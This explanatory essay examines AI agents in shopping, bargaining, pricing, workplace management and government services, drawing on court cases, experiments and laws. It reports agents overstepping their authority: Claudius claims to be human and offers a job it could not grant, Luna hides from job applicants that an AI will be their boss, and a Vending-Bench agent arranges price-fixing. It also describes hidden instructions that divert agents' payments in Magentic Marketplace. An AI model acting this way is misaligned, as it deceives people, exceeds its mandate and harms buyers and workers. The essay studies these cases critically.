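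On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction Ruling* (2026) reports that Amazon argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's ruling might "occupy the field" because there was little other case law. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

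The August ruling did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It also described a browser running on the user's own machine, so a version that worked differently could lead to a different result. The judges also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's computers. Amazon has pursued that argument. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by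 1 December the judge had cut back the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed.

The judges also stressed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the user. If courts keep treating the agent as her tool, she may use it on a shop's website without breaking the hacking law, but the shop might close her account for doing so, and she is responsible for what the agent orders.

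### Who decides which agents may enter a shop

Perplexity says the dispute is about users' freedom to choose their own AI. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. An agent can compare prices across shops for someone who has little time or cannot see the screen well. It also ignores advertising, from which Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon sells its own shopping agents too, so excluding a rival's would help protect both its advertising revenue and its agent sales.

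Amazon's case also has some merit. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a customer will find it harder to spot a thief with a stolen password. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports a complaint by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that agents often get prices wrong. Customers may blame the shop for these errors. Amazon also points out that food delivery apps let restaurants decide whether to take part. But Amazon's evidence of harm did not convince the appeals court. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

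In September 2026 Amazon also began blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them and that it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

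Whether an agent should identify itself is a separate question from whether a shop may block it. An agent that logs into someone's account should identify itself as an agent, with a credential if the shop accepts one. The login already reveals who the customer is, so hiding the agent protects little of the customer's privacy and makes security work harder. But a shop that can recognise every agent can also block every agent, including those that would lead its customers to a cheaper rival. A small shop that blocks agents does little harm, because buyers can go elsewhere. A very large platform should have to show a security reason for blocking agents and apply it equally to its own, and competition authorities could enforce this rule.

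### Whose interest a shopping agent serves

A human agent who buys for a client owes the client a duty of loyalty. The agent must act in the client's interest, disclose conflicts of interest and keep no secret profit. In 2004 a group of investors bought the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for €211.5 million. Cedar Capital, which negotiated for them, had arranged a €10 million fee from the seller without properly telling them. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that the fee belonged to the investors.

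Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so the duty would have to fall on the AI agent's provider. It is unclear how far existing law imposes it, and providers can try to exclude it in their terms. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers design systems to serve the user's interest and make any conflict of interest visible.

Buyers would find it hard to notice when a commission influences their agent's choice. Suppose two washing machines would suit the tenant, one at €380 and one at €395, and the seller of the second pays the agent's provider €30. If the agent picks the second, she loses €15, and the agent can justify the choice by citing a slightly better energy rating. An auditor could run 1,000 purchases twice, once showing the agent the commissions and once hiding them, and compare the choices. This would miss a preference that the provider had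 trained into the model, so the auditor should also check whether the agent picks sellers who pay commissions more often than independent shoppers do. A provider could avoid the conflict by charging users instead of sellers, but people who could not afford the fee would be left with agents that take commissions.

Loyalty also covers what the provider learns about the user. A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that after people switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of the pages they visited. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) notes that no independent technical finding backs these allegations. A company can defend its users' right to choose an agent and still have interests that conflict with theirs.

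Even a loyal agent has to work out what is in its user's interest. Her stated preference is what she asks for, and her considered preference is what she would want if she had the facts and time to think. Many systems learn from a third source, past behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that when people act on impulse, a platform that learns this way can make them worse off even as they use it more. An agent that learned from a man's past orders might conclude that he wanted more betting credit when he was trying to give up gambling.

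If the agent refused his order because it had decided what was good for him, it would take away his control over his own life. He can instead set a rule while he is calm, such as a 24-hour wait before any bet, and require the same wait before he can cancel the rule. In less serious cases, it is enough for the agent to inform the person. It can tell the tenant that the cheapest machine will cost her €40 more in electricity each year, and then buy the one she chooses.

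### Agents in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers tested how well agents shop in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and home-improvement firms, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The experiments used 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer valued it, minus the price.

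The best models came close to the highest possible score when the search showed them only the most suitable businesses. They did worse with a realistic search, and longer lists of results did not help, because most agents still contacted only a few businesses. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying fast as from making a better offer. If real agents did this, sellers would have more reason to buy faster servers than to improve what they sell. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by collecting offers for a minute and passing them on together in random order.

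The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity, warnings about competitors and hidden instructions. One leading model resisted all of these, but hidden instructions led some others to send every payment to the manipulative business. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may resist better.

Web pages can influence agents without deceiving them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents a mock online shop and randomly varied its layout. Moving a product to another position changed how often the agents bought it, and different models favoured different positions. A provider that updates its model could therefore shift sales from one seller to another without anyone intending it.

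### When one side has the better agent

In December 2025 Anthropic let 69 of its employees trade their own belongings through AI agents. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told an agent what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain. The agents then negotiated without consulting the employees, who later exchanged the goods. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

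Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model to represent them. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average. When both models sold the same item in different runs, the stronger one got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, as they rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. The participants were colleagues trading cheap things, so the gap might be smaller or larger among strangers bargaining over a car.

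In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), different models bargained as buyer and seller over real products, including electronics and cars. The choice of model again changed the price substantially. Some agents also overspent their budget or accepted unreasonable deals. As with the benefit agent's payments, a spending limit in the payment system is safer than an instruction to the agent.

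Buyers already differ in how well they bargain, so a cheap agent could well help a shy person more than an expensive one helps a confident person, if both would otherwise bargain alone. But a landlord who uses a strong agent with thousands of tenants can learn from each negotiation, while a tenant bargains over rent once every few years. Fixed public prices protect the tenant better than a slightly improved agent would. Where bargaining is normal, a consumer organisation could test agents against one another and publish how much money each one's users lose in worse deals, since users are unlikely to find this out themselves.

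### How prices can rise without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also harm buyers by learning to keep prices high together. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. If they compete, each earns €400 a day. If both charge the price a monopolist would choose, each earns €600. A shop that undercuts the other earns €900 that day. If the rival then cuts its own price and both earn €400 for the next two days, the first shop has made €1,700 over three days instead of €1,800. Once each shop expects this response, neither has a reason to undercut the other, even if they have never communicated.

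Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this behaviour. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a score of how much profit each one brings in each situation. The programs knew nothing about the market at first and could not send messages. The researchers measured the result as

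Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the main experiment with two sellers, Δ averaged about 0.85. In the kettle example, each shop would earn €570 a day. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting, and had not merely failed to find the competitive price.

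Critics objected that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which is too slow for most shops. Language models are much faster because they already have general knowledge about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave GPT-4 a similar pricing task for 300 rounds and told it to seek long-term profit. Prices settled well above the competitive level, but were lower when the instructions also mentioned that cheaper products usually sell more. So a manager could raise or lower prices by changing a sentence in the instructions, without thinking about collusion.

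Evidence from real markets is thinner. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but not at those without nearby competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Collusion would produce this pattern, but the researchers had to infer from pricing behaviour which stations used the software, so the result is only suggestive.

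### Why competition law struggles with it

US and EU law prohibit agreements and other coordination between competitors, but allow a firm to observe a rival's price and set its own accordingly. This is sensible, because a petrol station could not reasonably be ordered to ignore the prices posted across the road. Investigators usually prove a cartel with emails or records of meetings. If two pricing programs have learned to avoid undercutting each other, there may be no such evidence, and the managers may believe their firms are competing.

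Some price-fixing cases are easier. Competitors who agree to use the same software to fix prices are still breaking the law. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 because its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of such data. Agents that negotiate a cartel in words also leave evidence. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent running a vending machine business persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices. The messages were in the log, but a court would still have to decide whether a company had made an agreement that none of its staff knew about.

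To address collusion without messages, *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington 2018) proposes prohibiting pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. A regulator could test a program by simulating a price cut by a rival. Since a program that lowers its price in response may just be competing, the regulator would have to show that it cut its price further than was profitable in the short term and returned to the high price once the rival did. If the program uses a language model, the result could change whenever someone edits the model's instructions.

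A company that uses a pricing agent can run this test before launch and after each change. It should also keep phrases such as "avoid price wars" out of the agent's instructions and refuse any supplier that pools competitors' confidential data. Shopping agents may help as well, because undercutting is more profitable when buyers find the lower price immediately. But rivals can also see that price and respond sooner, so it is uncertain which effect would be stronger.

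### Separate markets and equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers markets in which agents trade mainly with one another. It classifies these markets by whether people designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, if nobody intervenes, a huge, unplanned market will emerge with few barriers separating it from the human economy. They favour designing markets deliberately, with barriers where useful, because agents trade too fast for people to step in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, which was partly driven by automated trading, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

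A barrier can limit such losses, but it also limits what agents can do. The tenant wants a real washing machine, and an agent cannot buy one with money that is worthless outside its own market. People may also get around the barrier, as players of online games do when they sell virtual gold for cash. For ordinary shopping, spending caps and a right to return goods seem more practical than a separate currency.

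Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each person's agent an equal amount of virtual currency, so that richer people could not outbid everyone else. The idea draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid with. In his account, the division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

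This could work for things that a public body should not sell for money. The benefit office could give every household 100 credits a month to bid for appointment times, and a tenant who works nights might spend them all on one late slot. Credits must not be exchangeable for cash, or the poorest households would soon sell theirs. Equal credits would still be unfair to a disabled tenant who can travel only at certain hours, so the office would have to reserve some slots or give her more credits. Dworkin recognised this problem and added a form of insurance against disability.

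Equal budgets also don't remove the advantage of having a better agent. Everyone in Anthropic's experiment had $100, and the people with the stronger model still did better. Market rules can reduce this advantage. If the office took one sealed bid per household and charged the winner the second-highest bid, a better agent could not gain by haggling, though it might still plan its bids over the month better than others.

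Feeding America, a network of US food banks, has run a market of this kind for about two decades, with people doing the bidding. It used to offer donated food to each food bank in turn, whether or not the food bank needed it. In 2005 it gave them an artificial currency to bid with instead, as Prendergast (2017) describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. Food banks that serve more people in need receive more of the currency, which they cannot exchange for dollars. Those with plenty of fresh produce could save up for pasta or cereal, and the supply of donated food grew. The designers, who included food bank directors, some of whom distrusted markets, let small food banks bid on credit or have someone else bid for them.

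## Using agents as staff or managers in a company

In a company, an agent can work under employees, give them orders, or advise the board. An accountant whose agent drafts her invoices can correct it when it gets one wrong. If an agent draws up the shifts and rates the work, the employees best placed to notice its mistakes also have to obey it. An agent that advises the board influences decisions that affect the whole company, even though it gives no orders. A company may also turn an agent into a manager without meaning to, for example if a supervisor starts approving the shifts it suggests without reading them.

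### Agents that work under people

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly paired each of 2,310 people with another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. People paired with an agent produced about 60% more per person, with better text but weaker images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The participants were strangers working on a short task, so the experiment can't show how a department changes after a year of working with an agent.

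An agent's colleagues in a department may give it conflicting instructions. The company should name one person who can change the agent's instructions, and everyone else should only be able to request work. Anthropic's shop experiment suggests what can happen when anyone can persuade the agent to change its decisions.

### An agent that ran a shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, a version of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop at Claudius's request and played the wholesaler.

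The shop lost money, and according to Anthropic the steepest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It once claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

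For the second phase, Claudius got newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. It still could not pay for anything without asking a human. Weeks with losses became rare. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

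Giving Claudius a manager helped much less. A second agent, the "CEO", set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved roughly eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of the CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An agent that only designed merchandise did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

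Some of the remaining mistakes could have been expensive at another company. The agents were about to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions when an employee warned them that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay it offered, $10 an hour, was below California's minimum wage.

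A company can use these errors as a list of things to test, but it can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would fail. There was no second shop for comparison, and the models, tools and instructions all changed in the same period. The customers worked for the developer, enjoyed tricking the agent and lost little when it failed. Anthropic has since replaced these models. Nobody's wages depended on Claudius, so the shop shows little about how an agent treats staff.

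### Agents that hire and schedule people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles inventory, prices and suppliers. Luna can also use the shop's security cameras, according to AI Directory.

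SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants at the interview that their only boss would be an AI agent. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. People signed the lease and helped with the permits.

Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the two employees' pay, according to Fortune (2026). This protection is sensible, but it means the experiment can't show how people fare when an agent controls their income. Most of the information about the shop comes from Andon Labs and reporters' short visits. Other companies that try this should tell applicants before the interview who will manage them, and name in the contract a human who can overrule the agent.

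### What being managed by an agent does to a worker

Software that isn't an agent already does much of this work. The OECD defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate what managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work (MindLounge, *Is the algorithm your boss?*, 2026). In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan (ITPro, *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*).

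A supervisor can watch one courier for a few minutes, while software can record every stop she makes. Constant recording can change how she works even if nobody punishes her, because she can't know which pause will count against her. It also lets the company raise the pace. If the company bases its target on the fastest tenth of couriers, the target gets harder for everyone else when a few of them speed up.

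A delivery driver loses discretion when an agent fixes the order of her stops. She may know that one customer is never home before six, but acting on that knowledge counts as a deviation from the route. More than 40% of platform workers, who get their jobs through apps such as Uber, report intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and work presented as a game with points and rewards, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). This figure mostly concerns older software, and agents could ease or worsen these problems.

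If a broken lift delays a courier, she can explain this to a human dispatcher, who may know the building and adjust the target. The older programs cannot process such an explanation. A language-model agent can, but if it has no authority to change the target, it can only apologise. If it does have the authority, it may give way too easily, as Claudius did with discounts, and the couriers who argue best will get the lightest routes. So the agent should be able to make small adjustments within published limits, and a named supervisor should handle everything else. An auditor should compare which couriers get the adjustments.

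### The employers' case for consistency

Human managers are often unfair too. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) studied performance ratings of 4,492 managers, each rated by several people, and attributed more than half of the variation to the habits of the individual rater. An employee's bonus can therefore depend heavily on which supervisor she has. Employers argue that software applies one standard to everyone, and its records make unequal treatment easier to find. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill on automated employment decisions in 2025, partly on the grounds that it could stop companies from using such tools to reward high performers (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

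A single standard can also be consistently wrong. Meta employees have complained that a disproportionate number of the people its AI tools picked for layoffs had taken medical leave, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that people thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them, because they expected it to ignore qualities that are hard to measure.

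A company can get much of the consistency by having the agent only compare supervisors' decisions. If one supervisor issues warnings for lateness that the others ignore, the personnel department can ask why.

### The rules on dismissal

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

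The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". Fisher Phillips, a law firm, criticised the same gap in the vetoed bill. An employer might claim that the system was one factor among many. However, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The penalty is $500 per violation, so a large company that wrongly handled 100 dismissals would owe $50,000. The state can also ask a court for punitive damages. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for damages under the law and obtain 12 months of their data. Legislators also removed the protections for gig workers, according to ITPro.

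The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a gig worker (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, according to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024). They also may not monitor private conversations, track workers off duty or predict who will join a union (Human Rights Watch, *EU*, 2026).

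| | California, SB 947 | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the protection | Employees of private and public employers | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed |
| What a human must do | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary measure that rests primarily on a system | Make every decision to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract |
| What the worker learns | That the employer relied on a system, whom to contact and, on request, which of her data it used | The reasons, in writing |
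| Review afterwards | None under this law | The platform must answer a request within two weeks |
| Role of workers' representatives | A union can agree to waive the law if its contract protects workers in other ways | The platform must consult them before it introduces or substantially changes a system |

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Eurofound (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has passed such a law, so many couriers still have to rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Even where countries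 have passed one, the directive would not cover a supermarket cashier whose manager is an agent.

### Whether a human signature changes the outcome

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found this review little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers contributed or how qualified they were. It therefore treated the decisions as automated.

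SB 947 could permit reviews that are nearly as thin. The reviewer may corroborate the system's result with the same data the system used. If a faulty location signal shows a courier at home during her shift, the reviewer will see the same signal and agree. An earlier version required an independent investigation by the reviewer, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final text allows but does not require the reviewer to consult personnel files, witnesses and colleagues, and nobody has to hear the worker before the decision.

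Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey in Texas in which nearly half of the workers whose accounts an algorithm had closed were later cleared. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the result suggests that many of the errors are found when someone reviews the case properly.

In an invented example, a delivery company's agent recommends 100 dismissals a year, 20 of them unjustified. A reviewer who only rereads the agent's data might stop 4 of those 20, while one who also speaks to each courier and her supervisor might stop 15. If the fuller review takes three hours a case, it takes 300 hours a year, less than two months' work for one person. Most companies dismiss few enough people to review every case this thoroughly, although a benefit office with 20,000 files a month can't.

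To limit automation bias, the reviewer should hear the worker's account before she sees the agent's recommendation. She also needs the authority to reject the recommendation without asking the manager who wanted the dismissal. If reviewers never reject a recommendation and tribunals keep overturning the dismissals they approved, the review isn't protecting anyone.

### What works councils and unions have obtained

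One worker can hardly negotiate the pace of a whole warehouse, even if she can challenge her own dismissal. In Germany, employees in many companies elect a works council to represent them. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

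This right depends on whether the employer can monitor employees through the tool. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used private accounts in a web browser, where the employer could not see what they did. An agent that assigns shifts and logs the results would be a much clearer case for co-determination.

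American unions have to win such terms through bargaining. The Teamsters union's contract with the delivery company UPS bars the company from firing workers solely because of satellite tracking data, unless the worker was dishonest. After striking for nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. Both terms cover only workers under those contracts, and most private-sector employees in the United States have no union.

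Consultation will probably cause some delay, and employers may object that representatives will block useful tools, but workers know things that the designers don't, such as which lifts are always broken. A trial at one site, with an end date and a right for the council to see complaints and injury figures, would give both sides evidence to discuss instead of predictions. The agreement should also cover later changes to the agent's goal, because changing "deliver on time" to "deliver faster than last month" could matter more than installing the agent did.

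### Agents in the boardroom

Directors must act with care and put the company's interests before their own. A court can order a director who fails to do so to pay damages, and may ban her from running companies. Neither penalty would work on an AI agent. Germany and Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, require every director to be a natural person. UK law requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows other companies to serve as directors, but an AI agent could not serve because it is not a legal person.

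Directors may still take advice from an agent, as long as they think for themselves. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that the directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on their staff and outside auditors, but the court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves. A director would find it hard to defend relying on an agent's summary instead.

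Most companies that announced AI board members have not made them full directors. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board with a vote. In practice VITAL was an observer that analysed data on possible investments, but the partners agreed not to invest unless its analysis supported the deal, which gave it something close to a veto. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company IHC introduced Aiden Insight as a non-voting AI observer.

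In 2025, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a voting AI board member called SKAI. If the human directors split evenly, the AI's vote would decide the matter, and nobody would be accountable for that vote. A board that wants an agent's opinion can record it in the minutes and still require a majority of the human directors to approve each decision.

Who controls the agent's instructions matters at least as much as its job title. Part of a board's job is to supervise the chief executive. If her staff choose which documents the board's agent reads and how it summarises them, she influences what the board learns about her. The board should therefore appoint someone outside management to run the agent, and directors should regularly compare its summaries with the original papers. They could also have it look for evidence against each of management's proposals, which a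 busy director may not have time to find.

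## Keeping a government answerable when agents do much of its work

A parliament supervises a government much as a board supervises a chief executive, but it has far more to supervise. Suppose agents do most of the work in 200 of a national government's services. A parliamentary committee that meets 40 times a year and examines the agents in one service at each meeting would need five years to cover them all, and by then developers would have replaced most of the models.

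Errors also spread between offices. The benefit office's agent might take a tenant's income from the tax authority's agent and the size of her household from the population registry's agent. If each of the three agents gets one file in a hundred wrong, and the errors are unrelated, about 3% of files contain a mistake. That is nearly 600 of the 20,000 monthly applications, compared with 200 if only one agent made errors. A tenant who wins her appeal at the benefit office may still find the same wrong income in her file when she applies for a childcare place.

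If government offices run their agents on a shared platform, one changed instruction can reach every office in a day. Agents that obey any order are therefore most dangerous when they work across a whole state.

### The United Arab Emirates' programme

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Over that period, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole departments on how well and how quickly they adopt the change.

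This gives a director a reason to convert a service before it is ready and to say little about one that goes wrong. The plan provides for introducing agents in phases and measuring their performance, but the departments being assessed will probably supply much of the data. The government could reduce the pressure by also assessing directors on error rates and on how many decisions are overturned on appeal.

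The first four agents followed in May. *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), a government account of the launch, describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams and a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for service staff. A third agent improves data checks and reviews in tax audits, and a fourth manages IT services and helps technicians. This puts the UAE ahead of Albania, where Diella's role in procurement is still planned. However, the account does not describe any of the four agents as deciding a citizen's case.

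The programme also covers policy work. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials attended a workshop in August on using agents in areas such as strategy, foresight and policy.

On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy, which aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This wording is looser than April's, because an agent that drafts letters for an official supports her work without deciding anything. The strategy also includes targets to train 80,000 employees, halve operation times, and improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. WAM, the state news agency, does not explain how the government will measure the improvement in quality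 and accuracy.

Some of the most concrete examples come from individual emirates, which run their own services. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists several. The table separates what officials have announced from what is known about use.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Agents in half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years | None; this is a target |
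| May | First four federal agents | The government launched them but gave no number of cases or errors |
| July | Ajman renews a trade licence with an agent | One completed transaction |
| By October | Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform processes 95% of requests using AI | Some licences and medical appointments renew automatically; the figure does not show how many requests AI decided |
| By October | Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous | The authority's own count; one payment reconciliation framework supports 13 of the 16 |
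| November | Federal strategy, a shared platform called FedAI, and Mira, an assistant for the public | Mira opens in March 2027 |

The Dubai figure shows how much the result depends on how services are counted. A single back-office improvement can convert 13 services at once. A ministry with ten services could reach 50% by converting its five least used ones, even if they made up only 3% of its cases. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a chief information officer at a finance company, says the target is achievable if it includes services that are merely "AI-assisted". He thinks a lack of trust and accountability still limits fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

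By late November the government had not published the share of federal services that agents handle, so outsiders can't tell whether it is on course. A useful figure would be based on cases instead of services, with separate shares for cases an agent decided and cases it only helped with.

### Checks inside the executive

In October, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, described the programme's safeguards in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. People and AI systems continuously audit the logs to check that agents stay within their authority. Officials also reviewed all government services and excluded about 30% of them for now because the risk of a mistake was too high. Al Olama said the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if the agent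 harms a citizen.

He also called any effect on a person's livelihood a "red line". The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that Mira's first services include issuing and renewing work permits, so it may soon test this rule. Most people in the UAE are foreigners, and many of them can stay only while they have a job. An agent would cross the red line if it could refuse a permit itself instead of only collecting the documents for an official to decide.

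Sorting services by risk and connecting all agents to one log are sensible measures that other governments could copy. But Al Olama's description comes from the government itself, and the control tower belongs to the executive that set the target. The UAE's Federal National Council can question ministers but can't block a law, and voters choose only half of its 40 members.

An elected government would have to give parliament a say in which services agents may run before they start running them. It would then have to give parliament regular figures on errors and overturned decisions for each service. Courts would need an official who answers for each agent, and the power to make the government correct every case affected by the same fault. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because people who challenged it could win only their own cases. Auditors would need to be able to read the control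 tower's logs without the minister's permission, choose their own samples and publish the results.

### How Britain's programme compares

The British government also wants to use AI widely. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) tells departments to look for promising uses, pilot them and expand those that work, but it does not set a share of services for agents to take over. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an agent for its public website, GOV.UK. The agent would start by helping people look for work.

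Britain's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the public register of algorithmic tools held only 33 records, although central departments had been required to use it since early 2024. The committee also warned that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated.

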